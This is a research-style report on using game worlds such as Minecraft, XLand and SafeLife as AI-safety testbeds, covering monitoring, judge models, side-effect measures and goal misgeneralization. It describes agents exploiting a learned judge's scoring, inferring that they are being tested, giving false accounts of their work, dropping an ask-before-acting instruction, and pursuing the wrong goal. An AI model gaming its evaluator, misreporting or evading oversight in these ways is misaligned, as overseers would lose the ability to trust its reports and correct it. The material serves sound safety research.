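| VPT | Keys and mouse | Designers, through rewards | Videos of players, then trial and error | Ten minutes | Almost none | None | Better at making iron pickaxes, worse at diamond ones |
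| SIMA 2 | Keys and mouse | A user, in words | A language model's training, plus recorded play | Often seconds | Instructions, conversation, reasoning | A user who can redirect it | Slightly below experienced players on short tasks |
| Gemini 4 team | Programs | Researchers, in one paragraph | A language model's training | 27 hours | Reasoning, chat, shared notes | An AI observer, and researchers who could stop the run | Faster than a typical player, far slower than the best |
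| Deployed coding agent | Programs, commands, file changes | A user, in words | A language model's training, plus the user's files | Up to forty minutes or more at a stretch | Throughout | A user who can approve, interrupt or answer questions | Varies by task |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) make a similar comparison in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. They rate systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy (how far a system acts without direction), efficacy (how much it can change, and how much that matters), goal complexity and generality. AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both score 3 for autonomy. Claude also scores 3 for efficacy, 4 for goal complexity and 3 for generality, while AlphaGo scores 1, 2 and 1. AlphaGo is therefore a poor model of a general agent mainly because it can do so little and have so few goals.

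### What the differences mean for safety

The harm an agent can do depends on its setting as well as the actions available to it. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme, an agent with almost complete control of a simulated world gets an efficacy score of 3, the same as an agent that can make only small changes to the physical world.

Faldor and colleagues gave each Gemini player its own cloud machine with a command line and web search, which let it do things its Minecraft character could not. A safety researcher could therefore also check whether such an agent looks for help or resources outside the game. None of the programs the players ran in Minecraft made a network request.

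Goals can go wrong in different ways depending on who sets them. Instructions in ordinary language leave gaps that XLand's coded goals do not. The Gemini team's instruction was unusually permissive, though, because it allowed any method within the rules of survival mode. Someone who asks a coding agent to fix a failing test doesn't usually say that any method will do, and would be annoyed if the agent deleted the test. A Minecraft instruction closer to that request would ask the agent to defeat the dragon without taking anything from villagers. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count a goal as more complex when the agent must achieve one thing without letting another happen.

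The source of an agent's knowledge helps explain its mistakes. An XLand agent has no concept of property, so if it took another player's things, it would not be ignoring a rule it had learned. A language model has been trained on text about property, theft and neighbours. If it takes apart someone's house, it may have failed to recognise the house, or it may have recognised it and continued anyway. These faults need different remedies. The training text also includes a good deal about AI safety tests, so the model may infer that it could be in one.

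Some failures, such as gradually losing track of instructions, take too long to appear in a two-minute XLand round. In deployment, Claude Code's longest stretches of unsupervised work have passed forty minutes, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Evaluators also want long tasks. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, has 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more.

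The Gemini run was long enough for the players' harness to condense their working memory. In real use, one OpenClaw agent lost its instruction to ask before acting when its memory was condensed in this way. The Gemini players are instructed to save anything they will need afterwards. A researcher could give such a team a rule in the first hour and check whether it still follows the rule in the twentieth.

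An agent that uses language can give a false account of what it did, which an XLand agent cannot do. Language-using agents can also write out their reasoning for researchers to examine, though that reasoning may not be the real cause of their actions.

Researchers can study whether an agent accepts correction only if an overseer corrects it. People often correct deployed coding agents. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. According to a summary in CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community*, new users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users do so in over 40%, but they also interrupt it more often. On the most complex tasks, the agent stops to ask a question more than twice as often as a person interrupts it.

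No person gave the Gemini team any input during the run, and the Observer had instructions never to interfere with the players' strategy. SIMA 2 can ask its user to clarify an ambiguous request, so in this respect it is closer to a deployed assistant than the Gemini team is.

### Whether the resemblance comes from the world or the agent

VPT, Dreamer 4 and the Gemini team all played Minecraft, but they have little in common. The usual case for open-ended worlds is that an agent with many possible actions and goals faces the kinds of choices that a general agent faces. Minecraft does offer an enormous choice of actions, but VPT's main version and Hafner and colleagues' Dreamer 4 are still very unlike an assistant. Neither can take a request, such as to leave the village alone, or explain why it dug a hole.

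The alternative view is that the resemblance comes from the agent. A network trained from scratch in an open world is a different kind of system from a deployed assistant, whereas a language model in a game can be the same system that people use at work. The Gemini players, for example, were ordinary coding agents. They had the same general instructions as in any other setting, which were to check their results, report honestly and pursue the objective without exploiting flaws in the environment. Only the objective, a short description of the setting and a note about teammates were specific to Minecraft.

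If a Gemini model playing a game deceived a teammate, the deception would come from a model that companies can also use on their own code. An XLand agent that removes its opponent is much weaker evidence about how any product would behave.

Using a language model doesn't by itself make a game agent resemble a general AI agent. Voyager used an unmodified GPT-4, but some of its habits may have come from its restrictive harness. The Gemini players' honesty may likewise have come partly from being instructed to be honest, and a company could deploy the same model without that instruction.

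Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same underlying model can be a very different agent depending on its environment and tools. For example, a language model that could leak a confidential message while answering email has no chance to do so while playing chess. Most plausibly, an agent has its own tendencies, and its environment determines how many of them can show. An open action space lets more of them show, but it can't give VPT the tendencies of an assistant.

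Agents that learn from scratch are still worth studying, because companies also use reinforcement learning on language models. Researchers can retrain a small game agent many times, changing one thing each time, which would be far too expensive with a leading language model. The XLand agent that repeatedly lifted and dropped a sphere is useful evidence of how a reward can produce a strange habit. That evidence is about a training method, though, and a hospital couldn't use it to predict how a particular assistant will behave.

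### What tuning a model for play changes

SIMA 2 falls between these two kinds of agent, because it is a language model that Google DeepMind modified to play games. *SIMA 2* reports that ordinary Gemini models, using a keyboard and mouse in ten training worlds, succeeded on few of the tasks that a program could check. Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2% and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%, although the researchers had put considerable effort into writing instructions that would get the models to format their actions correctly. The agent SIMA 2, which started from Flash-Lite, succeeded on about two-thirds of its tasks in the games it had trained on.

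So in 2025, anyone who wanted a language model to play from the screen had to train it for the purpose. That training affected its other abilities. The team tested SIMA 2 on coding problems, competition mathematics and difficult science questions, and compared its scores with those of the same Gemini model without the game training:

| Test | Change after learning from recorded play | Change after reinforcement learning as well |
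|---|---|---|
| Coding | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Mathematics | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Science | −16.3% | −19.5% |

These are relative changes. If the original model had answered 80% of the science questions correctly (an invented figure), SIMA 2 would answer about 64%.

The SIMA Team calls this a minor regression, and it is minor compared with the total loss of conversational ability that other researchers have seen after training on actions alone. But a loss of nearly a fifth, despite the team's efforts to preserve Gemini's other skills, is harder to dismiss in safety testing. The three tests measure knowledge and problem-solving, so they don't show whether the training also changed how readily the model refuses a harmful request, admits a mistake or asks permission. If it did, SIMA 2's behavior in a game would be a poor guide to the behavior of the Gemini model that people use.

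Researchers could look for such changes by giving both models the same conduct tests outside the game. They could also separate the decisions from the controls. When the larger Gemini Pro gives instructions to the tuned SIMA 2, for example, researchers could study Gemini Pro's decisions and use SIMA 2 only to carry them out. If a villager's fence were broken, they could read the instructions to see whether Gemini Pro had called for that or SIMA 2 had done it without being told to.

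The Gemini 4 players avoided the problem because they acted through code, which their model could already write. However, they received lists of blocks where a person would see a house. For now, researchers have to choose between an agent that sees the game as a human player does and one that uses the same model that is deployed, although newer models may need less tuning than those of 2025.

### Agents that fail at easier games

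An agent can also look more general than it is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that had mastered Atari games on easier versions of the same games. Earlier researchers had mostly made games harder, but an agent may do worse at a harder game only because it is harder. An agent that understood the original game should cope with an easier version.

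In the table-tennis game Pong, the computer's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its position is a good clue to the ball's height, and agents learn to rely on it. Blüml and colleagues altered the game's memory so that the computer's paddle stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. Returning the ball is no harder, but the agent plays worse without the clue. The usual maps of which parts of the screen influence an agent don't reveal this reliance, because they highlight the ball and both paddles, as expected.

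Other changes made the games even easier. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the researchers stopped all the cars. In Kangaroo, where a mother has to reach her joey, they removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts.

About 130 people and several kinds of agent were tested on easier versions of 15 games, one version per game. People scored higher than on the originals in 13 games, often by a lot, and lower in *Bank Heist* and *Ms. Pac-Man*. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its score in ten. The comparison somewhat favours the people, who always played the easier version last and may still have been learning, while the agents had finished training. But practice can't explain why the agents got so much worse.

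The Pong agent just stops playing well, so its failure isn't goal misgeneralization. Blüml and colleagues mention a closer case in the original Kangaroo, where agents concentrate on fighting enemies instead of rescuing the joey.

Each of these agents had trained on a single Atari game, so the results don't carry over directly to XLand, where the training tasks vary widely. An agent can't rely on an opponent's position as a clue if opponents behave differently from one task to the next. But varying the tasks removes only the coincidences that differ between them, and the XLand agent fell into the chasm because of one that stayed the same throughout training. Blüml and colleagues also note that in earlier work, generating new levels automatically didn't prevent agents from learning the wrong goal.

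The same method could test whether an agent behaves safely. A Minecraft agent that has never damaged a village may have learned to leave houses alone, or it may only be avoiding the iron golems that guard villages and attack troublemakers. A researcher could remove the golems, which makes the task easier, and see whether the agent damages the houses. The test would be worth running on language-model agents too. Blüml and colleagues' results show that a high score can't rule out reliance on shortcuts, though they don't show that language-model agents rely on them.

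### Breadth and superhuman strength

Some safety researchers worry most about systems far more capable than people, but most agents in open-ended game worlds are still not superhuman players. Board-game engines are superhuman, but only at one game. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe a scale that rates breadth and skill separately. It classes AlphaGo as a "virtuoso" narrow system, comparable to the top 1% of skilled adults, while general systems of around 2024 reached only "emerging", roughly the level of an unskilled person. General systems have improved a great deal since then, and METR has measured a steady exponential rise in the length of tasks that models can complete.

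The Gemini team's 27 hours is less than the 45 hours the median person takes to finish Minecraft, according to figures from the website HowLongToBeat that Faldor and colleagues cite. But the team's four agents played for about 109 hours in total, and the record for a person in a random world is under seven minutes.

The team's abilities were also very uneven. To find the stronghold, janesick threw two Eyes of Ender, which fly towards it, recorded their positions every 50 milliseconds, and calculated where their paths crossed. The calculated point was 1.3 kilometres from the village and only 43 metres from the right room. Few people could match that without a computer. Yet the dragon killed the players 69 times, and they spent more than seven hours in its dimension before auratian pointed out that the crystals kept healing the dragon.

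Game worlds can show only a limited amount about superhuman systems. One major worry is that people won't be able to tell whether such a system's plans are good or dangerous. A Go player may be unable to tell whether one of AlphaGo's moves is good, but a move in Go can't hurt anyone. An agent can do damage in Minecraft, but an experienced player can usually work out what it is trying to do. At one point, all four Gemini players jumped into the void and died within six minutes of each other. An experienced player would recognise this as a common shortcut home, though it might alarm someone new to the game. In this case, the jumps also emptied the dragon's dimension so that the dragon, which had got stuck, would reset.

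Researchers could ask beginners to supervise agents that know a game much better than they do, then have experts check which of the beginners' decisions were right. This would be useful practice for supervising more capable systems, but if an agent were superhuman, no experts could check the decisions.

Some of these agents are already superhuman in at least one respect, speed. Andrzejewski's agent and the Gemini team both acted too fast for people to approve every action. Their overseers therefore have to rely on automatic monitors, checks on a sample of actions and a stop button, as they would with a more capable system.

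An agent's speed is an easier problem for human overseers than superior strategy, because researchers can replay a recording slowly and work out what the agent did. Extra time might not help if the agent's plans were beyond human understanding. Fast game agents are therefore well suited to testing alarms and stop buttons, which have to work in real time, but much less useful for finding out whether people can judge a plan they could never have come up with themselves.

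## Whether success and harm can still be measured cheaply

An alarm is only useful if a program can recognise what should set it off. This is easy for some goals, such as crafting a gold pickaxe, one of the 1,581 MineDojo tasks that Fan and colleagues supplied with an automatic check. XLand's goals are just as easy to check.

The same collection has 1,560 "creative" tasks without such a function, including building a haunted house with a zombie inside. A program could confirm that a zombie is between four walls, but not that the house looks haunted. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks a program can check tend to be narrower and less open-ended, so using only those tasks loses some of Minecraft's realism.

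Open-ended tasks are also harder to write. Zheng and colleagues found that MineDojo's creative list included both "build a nether portal" and "make a nether portal" as separate tasks. Other tasks, such as designing a transport system for a city, would be extremely hard even for people.

### How Google DeepMind scored SIMA 2

Google DeepMind needed to score SIMA 2 on thousands of attempts in very different games. *SIMA 2* describes three methods:

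| Method | What it uses | Where the team used it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state | Positions of objects, items obtained, events in the game | Three research worlds, and Minecraft through MineDojo |
| Screen and controls | On-screen text, pixel colours, the agent's key presses | Eight commercial games |
| Human ratings | Five people's verdicts on each video | Six of those eight games |

Only the first method reads the game's internal state directly. Commercial games don't usually expose it, so the team relied on a proxy, mainly on-screen text. If a message appears confirming that the player has picked up berries, a program can read it and record a success. Someone has to write each check by hand, but it then costs very little to run on any number of attempts. Human ratings cover tasks that neither kind of program can check. They cost the most, and the team collected five per video because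 raters don't always agree.

The team also repaired its automatic checks in three ways, one of which was to require the right text to stay on screen for several seconds in many tasks. Some of the earlier checks recorded a success as soon as the text appeared, so an agent clicking through menus at random could pass by briefly opening the right one. The new requirement favours agents that stop because they think they have finished.

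For some tasks, the team also limited how many actions an agent may take after succeeding. Without this limit, an agent would still pass if it picked up the berries but failed to detect that it had finished and went on to do something else. A user would find it hard to give such an agent a second instruction.

The third change was to add many more chains of tasks, in which the agent gets each instruction after completing the previous one and must complete them all. Without these chains, an agent that does well on single instructions could look more reliable than it is. If an agent completes each step 80% of the time, and its failures are independent, it will complete a chain of three 51% of the time.

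These repairs make a recorded success more likely to be real, but the checks can still detect only what shows up on the screen or in the agent's key presses. That is a bigger problem for measuring harm than success, because games tend to notify players when they collect something but seldom when they trample someone's crops on the way.

SIMA 2 roughly doubled the first SIMA's success rate on both the tasks scored automatically and those scored by people, which is mildly reassuring about the automatic checks. But the two sets contained different tasks, so the result doesn't show how often a program and a person would agree about the same video.

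### Human judges in BASALT

The BASALT contests used human judges for everything. There were four tasks:

- Find a cave, starting on a grassy plain.
- Make a waterfall in the mountains and take a scenic picture of it.
- Build an animal pen beside a village house and lure in two animals of the same kind.
- Build a house in the style of the village, without damaging the village.

The organisers withheld a reward so that agents would have to learn the tasks from people. A program can detect falling water, but it can't easily tell whether a picture of it is scenic. Milani and colleagues report that GoUp, the 2022 winner, made a waterfall almost as often as people did. The judges still rated it much lower than people on other things, including its choice of location and the quality of its picture.

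Shah and colleagues describe how agents were ranked from judges' choices. A judge read the task description, watched videos of two agents attempting the task in the same world, and chose the better one. TrueSkill, a rating system much like the ones used in chess, estimated each agent's skill from many such choices, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. The organisers planned to pick the most informative pairings and to continue until the ranking was reasonably stable.

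They then rescaled the scores on each task to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and averaged each agent's four results. The rescaling was meant to stop any one task from dominating, but it didn't entirely succeed. The *Retrospective on the 2021 BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* reports that the top team scored 2.81 on the waterfall task and below zero on both the cave and house tasks, while the runner-up scored above zero on all four. In a safety test, an average like this could hide an agent's bad behavior on a single task.

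These were some of the overall scores in 2022:

| Player | Score |
|---|---|
| Two human experts | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp (first place) | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second place) | 0.13 |
| The organisers' imitation-trained agent | −0.32 |
| Agent pressing keys at random | −1.35 |

No trained agent in the detailed comparison beat the human experts on any of the qualities the judges rated. This result is dated, because the contest took place before language-model agents played Minecraft. The scores also only rank the agents against each other. They don't show whether any agent finished a house, and the agent ranked least harmful might still wreck the village.

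The ranking didn't always reward what the organisers hoped to encourage, either. GoUp's team used hand-written scripts for the parts of the tasks that people could easily describe and machine learning for the rest, which the rules allowed. Another team, KAIROS, followed the spirit of the contest more closely with a method that learned from people's preferences, but finished slightly below the organisers' baseline. Milani and colleagues note that teams can usually find a way to place well in such contests without following their intent. They had offered separate research prizes for this reason, and KAIROS won one.

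Human judgement was expensive and uneven. The 2022 evaluation took 65 paid workers 273 hours to make 3,049 comparisons, or more than five minutes each. The organisers discarded the work of some people, such as those who gave the same answer every time. Judges called 80% of the comparisons a draw in 2021, and between 27% and 44% in 2022, depending on the task. The agents had improved, but the organisers had also hired judges through a different service, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from better agents.

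Even the dataset of human recordings uses a proxy for success. It counts a recording as successful if the player chose to end it, rather than dying or running out of time. By that measure, people succeeded at building the house 92% of the time, but a recording could count as a success without anyone checking the village for damage.

### Replacing the judges with models

Milani and colleagues released their comparisons partly so that others could develop automatic judges. Fan and colleagues had already built one, MineCLIP, which scores how well a few frames of play match a written description. They trained it on 640,000 short clips paired with what the narrator was saying at the time.

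To test MineCLIP as a judge, Fan and colleagues asked people to collect 100 successes and 100 failures for each of four creative tasks: finding a nether portal, finding an ocean, digging a hole and laying carpet. They reported its agreement with people as an F1 score, which combines two kinds of accuracy:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision (*P*) is the share of the judge's "yes" verdicts that are correct, and recall (*R*) is the share of true cases that the judge finds. MineCLIP scored at least 97% on all four tasks.

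Fan and colleagues then used MineCLIP both to train agents on these tasks and to grade the results. By MineCLIP's grading, the agent trained to lay carpet succeeded 98% of the time. An agent that had learned to exploit MineCLIP's errors would also have scored high. The earlier test makes this less worrying, but its videos didn't come from agents trained to maximize MineCLIP's score.

Zheng and colleagues gave MineCLIP a harder test: choosing the better of two attempts at the same task. Its average F1 score was only 34.6%. MineCLIP was trained only to match clips with words, so the test partly measured an ability it wasn't built for. Still, its near-perfect agreement on four simple tasks was a poor guide to its performance on others.

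The MCU test suite uses GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, as the judge. Before seeing any video, the model writes criteria for the task under six headings: progress, control of actions, use of materials, efficiency, recognising errors and creativity. It then looks at one frame in every 30, cites evidence for each heading, and gives a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. An agent that gathers the materials for a cake but never bakes it can therefore earn partial credit.

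To check the judge, Zheng and colleagues recruited 20 expert players and compared their choices with the model's on 236 pairs of videos. The model's F1 score averaged 91.5% over the six headings. The claim that MCU agrees with people 91.5% of the time comes from this score, which covers only choosing the better of two attempts. The researchers had also left out every pair that people called a tie or considered equally bad. The score was 84% on task progress alone, and for crafting tasks it was 62%.

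Zheng and colleagues also asked people to score single videos, which is closer to what a safety monitor has to do. On task progress, the correlation between the model's scores and people's was 0.78, nearly as high as the 0.83 between different people. The model was also about eight times cheaper and five times faster than people on a batch of 30 videos.

MCU has no category for harm. The closest is control of actions, which covers unnecessary behavior. Sampling one frame in 30 would also be risky for a safety test, because at Minecraft's 20 frames a second it gives one image every 1.5 seconds, and an agent can break a window in less time.

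### When the judge becomes the target

SIMA 2's self-improvement loop depends even more heavily on a learned judge. One Gemini model looks at the game and proposes a task. SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The system then trains SIMA 2 on its own scored attempts and repeats the process. The researchers had adjusted the judge's instructions until its scores matched people's preferences on a small set of videos.

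They first tried this with a fixed list of tasks in ASKA, the Viking game that SIMA 2 had never trained on. It initially succeeded on less than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds, it scored above 50 on every task, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game.

SIMA 2 was trained to get high scores from Gemini, the same model that measured this improvement. Some of the gain could therefore have come from learning what Gemini scores highly rather than getting better at the tasks. If Gemini tends to score standing near a campfire as putting it out, training will reward standing near campfires, and the score will go up. The comparison with people is particularly weak evidence, since the people hadn't practised for Gemini's scoring.

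A separate test suggests that much of the improvement was real. The researchers ran the loop with tasks that Gemini proposed, then gave the resulting agent instructions by hand and tracked its progress through the game's series of tools and buildings. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour, a result that doesn't depend on Gemini's judgment.

The researchers also ran the loop in realistic scenes generated by another model, Genie 3. After practising only in cities, SIMA 2 improved on most tasks in natural landscapes, again according to Gemini. Independent evidence is harder to find in generated scenes because they have no internal list of objects for a program to check. Researchers get more variety as they move from Minecraft to commercial games and then to generated worlds, but they have less access to the ground truth.

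Gemini's scoring guide also rewards directness, meaning the agent shouldn't do anything unnecessary. That discourages some side effects, such as digging holes for no reason, but it could encourage others. If the shortest way to the campfire goes through a vegetable patch, an agent that walks around the patch may look less direct than one that tramples it.

### Why rare violations cause false alarms

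Even a judge that nobody has trained against can mislead researchers who are looking for something rare. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a judge is wrong 8.5% of the time on every kind of case. (MCU's 91.5% doesn't mean this, but it makes a convenient starting point.) The judge reviews 1,000 runs, and the agent really did harm a village in 20 of them. On average, these would be the results:

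| | Judge flags the run | Judge passes the run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 18.3 | 1.7 | 20 |
| No harm | 83.3 | 896.7 | 980 |
| Total | 101.6 | 898.4 | 1,000 |

The judge finds about 18 of the 20 violations, which sounds good. But it flags about 102 runs in all, so the chance that a flagged run is a real violation is only

$$\frac{18.3}{101.6} \approx 18\%$$

The false alarms outnumber the real ones because far more runs are harmless than harmful. The judge's F1 score here is about 30%, but it would have been 91.5% if half of the runs had been harmful. A judge's score on a balanced set of examples can therefore be a poor guide to how it will do when violations are rare.

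The number of flags is also a poor measure of how safe an agent is. If an agent committed 2 violations in 1,000 runs, the judge would flag about 87 runs. If it committed 20, the judge would flag 102, and chance alone could shift either figure by about nine.

The judge is still useful for deciding which videos people should watch. At the pace of the BASALT judges, people would need about 90 hours to review all 1,000 videos, but only about nine to review the 102 that the judge flagged. They would miss the one or two violations that the judge passed, so they should also check a sample of the other videos.

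Using several raters would reduce the errors in this illustration. If five people each made mistakes 8.5% of the time, independently, their majority vote would be wrong only about 0.5% of the time. It would flag around 25 of the 1,000 runs, and 20 of those would be real violations. Asking the same model five times may help much less, because it could make the same mistake each time.

### What a log of the world can establish

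A program that reads the game's state avoids most of these errors. A Minecraft server can record which blocks each player broke or placed, what they took from each chest, and who hurt whom. With this record, researchers can check whether the agent violated exact rules against changing any block inside the village, taking anything from another player's chest, or injuring a villager. The check takes almost no compute per run and doesn't depend on where a camera was pointing.

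The hard part is choosing the rules. Minecraft's ordinary blocks have no owners, so researchers have to mark the village boundary and decide which chests belong to whom. A ban on changing any block in the village would also penalize an agent that put out a fire by removing a burning plank. A list of rules also covers only the kinds of harm someone thought of in advance.

One way around this is to measure everything the agent changed. To do that, researchers need to know what would have happened without the agent, because much of the world changes anyway. Crops grow, animals wander, and exploding monsters called creepers leave craters. Simply comparing the world before and after would count these changes too.

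*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a small world for measuring this. It uses the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which each square of a grid is alive or dead. A dead square comes to life if it has exactly three living neighbours, and a living square survives only if it has two or three. Simple patterns can grow, oscillate or collapse, so a small disturbance may have large effects later.

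The agent moves around the grid, adding and removing living cells. It earns points for creating patterns in blue areas and removing red patterns. Nearby green patterns earn it no points, and many are fragile. The environment tests whether the agent leaves them alone without being told to.

When the agent has finished, the test makes a copy of the starting position and runs it for the same number of steps without the agent. It then continues both versions for another 1,000 steps and records how often each square contains each kind of cell. For cell type α at position *x*, with *n* = 1,000 recorded states, this is

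$$\rho_\alpha(x) = \frac{\text{number of states with } \alpha \text{ at } x}{n}$$

Using many states matters because some patterns oscillate and others change at random. Two snapshots might differ only because they show a pattern at different points in its cycle.

The test then compares the two maps using the earth mover's distance, which treats each map as piles of earth and finds the least work needed to turn one into the other. Moving a cell by a distance of *d* squares costs

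$$\tanh(d/5)$$

An agent that leaves the green patterns as they would have been scores 0. A cell that ends up one square from where it would have been adds about 0.2 to the score, a cell five squares away adds about 0.76, and a cell that disappears adds 1.

The agents that Wainwright and Eckersley trained to earn points did not come close to zero side effects. Their side effects fell by 30–50% early in training, as they stopped acting at random, but further gains in skill didn't make them safer. In some levels, the agent could reach the exit through a fragile green pattern or a sturdy yellow one that would soon regrow. The green one was easier to walk through, so an efficient agent would destroy it.

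They also trained agents with a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its state at the start of the level. In unchanging levels, a moderate penalty reduced the damage somewhat, and a large one made the agents do almost nothing. In levels with random growth, the penalty backfired. The agents lost points for changes they hadn't caused, so they learned to destroy the sources of growth.

A training penalty that compares the world with one where the agent never acted may reward the agent for undoing its own good work. Another option is to compare, at each moment, with what would happen if the agent stopped acting. But Wainwright and Eckersley point out that for an agent driving a car, the least disruptive choice might then seem to be taking its hands off the wheel.

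SafeLife 1.0 reserves its side-effect measure for testing, because an agent trained on it could learn to protect green cells in particular and remain careless about everything else. The same caution would apply to a count of broken blocks in Minecraft. SIMA 2's fixed-task experiment did not take this precaution and used the same judge for both training and testing.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) uses SafeLife to test a more general penalty, which encourages an agent to preserve its ability to pursue another goal as well as its own. The paper describes SafeLife as a much harder test than the earlier safety gridworlds, which had a few fixed layouts, each with one immediate side effect.

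### Using the same method in Minecraft

SafeLife's levels are only 26 squares wide, and an ordinary processor can run thousands of steps a second. Minecraft is far larger and slower, but a comparison run needs no calls to a language model, so it would add little to the cost of an experiment like the Gemini team's, where model use alone cost hundreds of dollars.

Minecraft normally simulates only the areas near players, so crops in an empty world would hardly grow. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to keep the relevant areas active, perhaps by placing an idle player there. They would also need several comparison runs, because a seed fixes the starting world but not every later event. SafeLife's random regions also vary between runs. Two runs without an agent differ there by about 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells, and halving that error takes four times as many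 recorded states.

Comparing runs with and without the agent can reveal harm that a list of the agent's actions would miss. Suppose an agent leaves a gate open, and that night a zombie walks in and kills a villager. The server log records the zombie as the killer. In the runs without the agent, the gate stays shut and the villager is usually alive in the morning, which suggests that the agent caused the death.

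But the comparison doesn't show who was responsible. Another player may have seen the open gate and ignored it, or asked the agent to leave it open. Wainwright and Eckersley say that a full account of an agent's effects would need theories of causality and moral responsibility, which they don't attempt. A measure of change also doesn't distinguish good effects from bad ones. Building a wall that saves the villagers would count as a large side effect unless someone had decided beforehand to exclude it.

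### Intent and deception

If an agent takes three planks from the wall of a house, the server records the same events whether the agent failed to recognise the house or knew that someone lived there.

A record of blocks also isn't enough to identify deception. If an agent tells a teammate that it left the village alone, researchers can use the log to prove the statement false, but not to show that the agent was lying. For example, the Gemini player auratian made its false announcement because it trusted its own program's output. To tell a mistake from a lie, researchers need to know what information the agent had, and preferably what it would have said if that information had been different.

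To test whether the agent took the planks because it didn't know the house belonged to another player, researchers can restart the same game world with a sign on the house that says so. If the agent takes the planks just as often over many runs, and the sign appears in its reasoning, ignorance is no longer a plausible explanation. The server can count the missing planks automatically in every run.

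Researchers still need human readers or a trained judge model to interpret the agent's messages and reasoning. This takes no less work in Minecraft than in a simulated office, and a judge model looking for rare lies will raise the same kind of false alarms as one looking for rare damage.

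## What safety experiments in these worlds have found

An agent may take planks from a house because it learned the wrong goal in training. DeepMind researchers came across an agent with the wrong goal in a 3D world of obstacles and coloured spheres while they were studying something else.

### Following the wrong partner

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) describes an agent meant to learn by watching others. The agent had to visit spheres in a particular order. The order changed at random each round, and nobody told the agent what it was. The agent received a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. It could have found the order by trial and error, but in some rounds it had a partner, a program that knew the order and followed it. The agent learned to follow the partner and, because the partner sometimes vanished partway through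 a round, to remember the route and continue alone. After training, it usually got the order right on the first attempt.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested the same agent with other partners, including an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it and collected one penalty after another. It scored far worse than an agent that did nothing or moved at random, which would usually have scored 0 or 1.

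There was no mistake in the reward. The designers paid the agent only for visiting the right spheres, never for staying close to its partner. But the partner in training was always right, so two different goals would have produced the same behavior:

| Situation | If the goal is the right order | If the goal is to follow the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Training, with the expert present | Follows the expert and earns rewards | Follows the expert and earns rewards |
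| Training, after the expert has left | Repeats the route and earns rewards | Repeats the route and earns rewards |
| Test, with the anti-expert | Tries other orders after the first penalties | Keeps following and collects penalties |

Let *f*<sub>1</sub> be a network that pursues the right order, *f*<sub>2</sub> one that follows its partner, and *s* the score that the designers use. Then

$$s(f_1, D_{\text{train}}) \approx s(f_2, D_{\text{train}}), \qquad s(f_1, D_{\text{test}}) > s(f_2, D_{\text{test}})$$

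where *D*<sub>train</sub> and *D*<sub>test</sub> are the situations in training and in the test. Training uses only the scores on the left, which are about equal. Which network it produces therefore depends on chance, such as the random values the network starts with, and on what this kind of network learns most easily.

Shah and colleagues also turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the arena and did nothing coherent. They don't count this as goal misgeneralization, because the agent had lost its skills along with its goal. When it was with the anti-expert, it could still steer skillfully past the obstacles. Their definition requires that an agent could still do the intended task, perhaps after a little tuning, and that it behaves as though it were pursuing a different one, but not that the network contains anything like a desire.

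The agent also received its reward as an input during play, unlike XLand's agents, so it could in principle have noticed from the penalties that something was wrong and begun to explore.

It is less certain what the agent had learned. The original researchers had already seen it follow a wrong demonstration and then repeat the wrong route after the partner had gone, so "follow the partner" isn't a complete description. They couldn't tell whether it remembered a path through the arena or the order of the spheres, and suggested testing this by moving the spheres when the partner leaves while keeping the order the same. The agent was also trained to predict where the partner was, which earned no reward but may have made following easier to learn.

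### Remedies, and some simpler cases

The obvious remedy, which the original researchers proposed, is to train the agent with bad partners as well as good ones. Shah and colleagues tested the same idea on a different agent and found that more varied training prevented its failure. That agent, also described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), had learned to collect a coin that always lay at the end of a game level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

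As with the chasm in XLand, though, the designers have to know what to vary. Shah and colleagues point out that many features stay fixed throughout any training, and give the example of an assistant that learned to book restaurant tables before the pandemic and kept booking them during it.

They also suggest keeping several networks that all did well in training and asking a person whenever the networks disagree. In the arena, a network that had learned the order and one that had learned to follow the partner would choose different actions soon after the first penalty. But a large enough collection of networks may disagree about almost everything, and the agent would then stop to ask too often to be useful.

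Shah and colleagues' smaller experiments in grid worlds show how a test can miss a wrong goal by ending too soon. In one, an agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields that destroy a monster on contact. The researchers trained one version in rounds of 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always present and shields were useful. When they then let it play for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields and neglected the apples. A version trained in rounds of 100 steps behaved almost exactly like one trained in rounds of 200. These results are averages over 100 rounds for each agent, and the agents differed only in the length of their training rounds.

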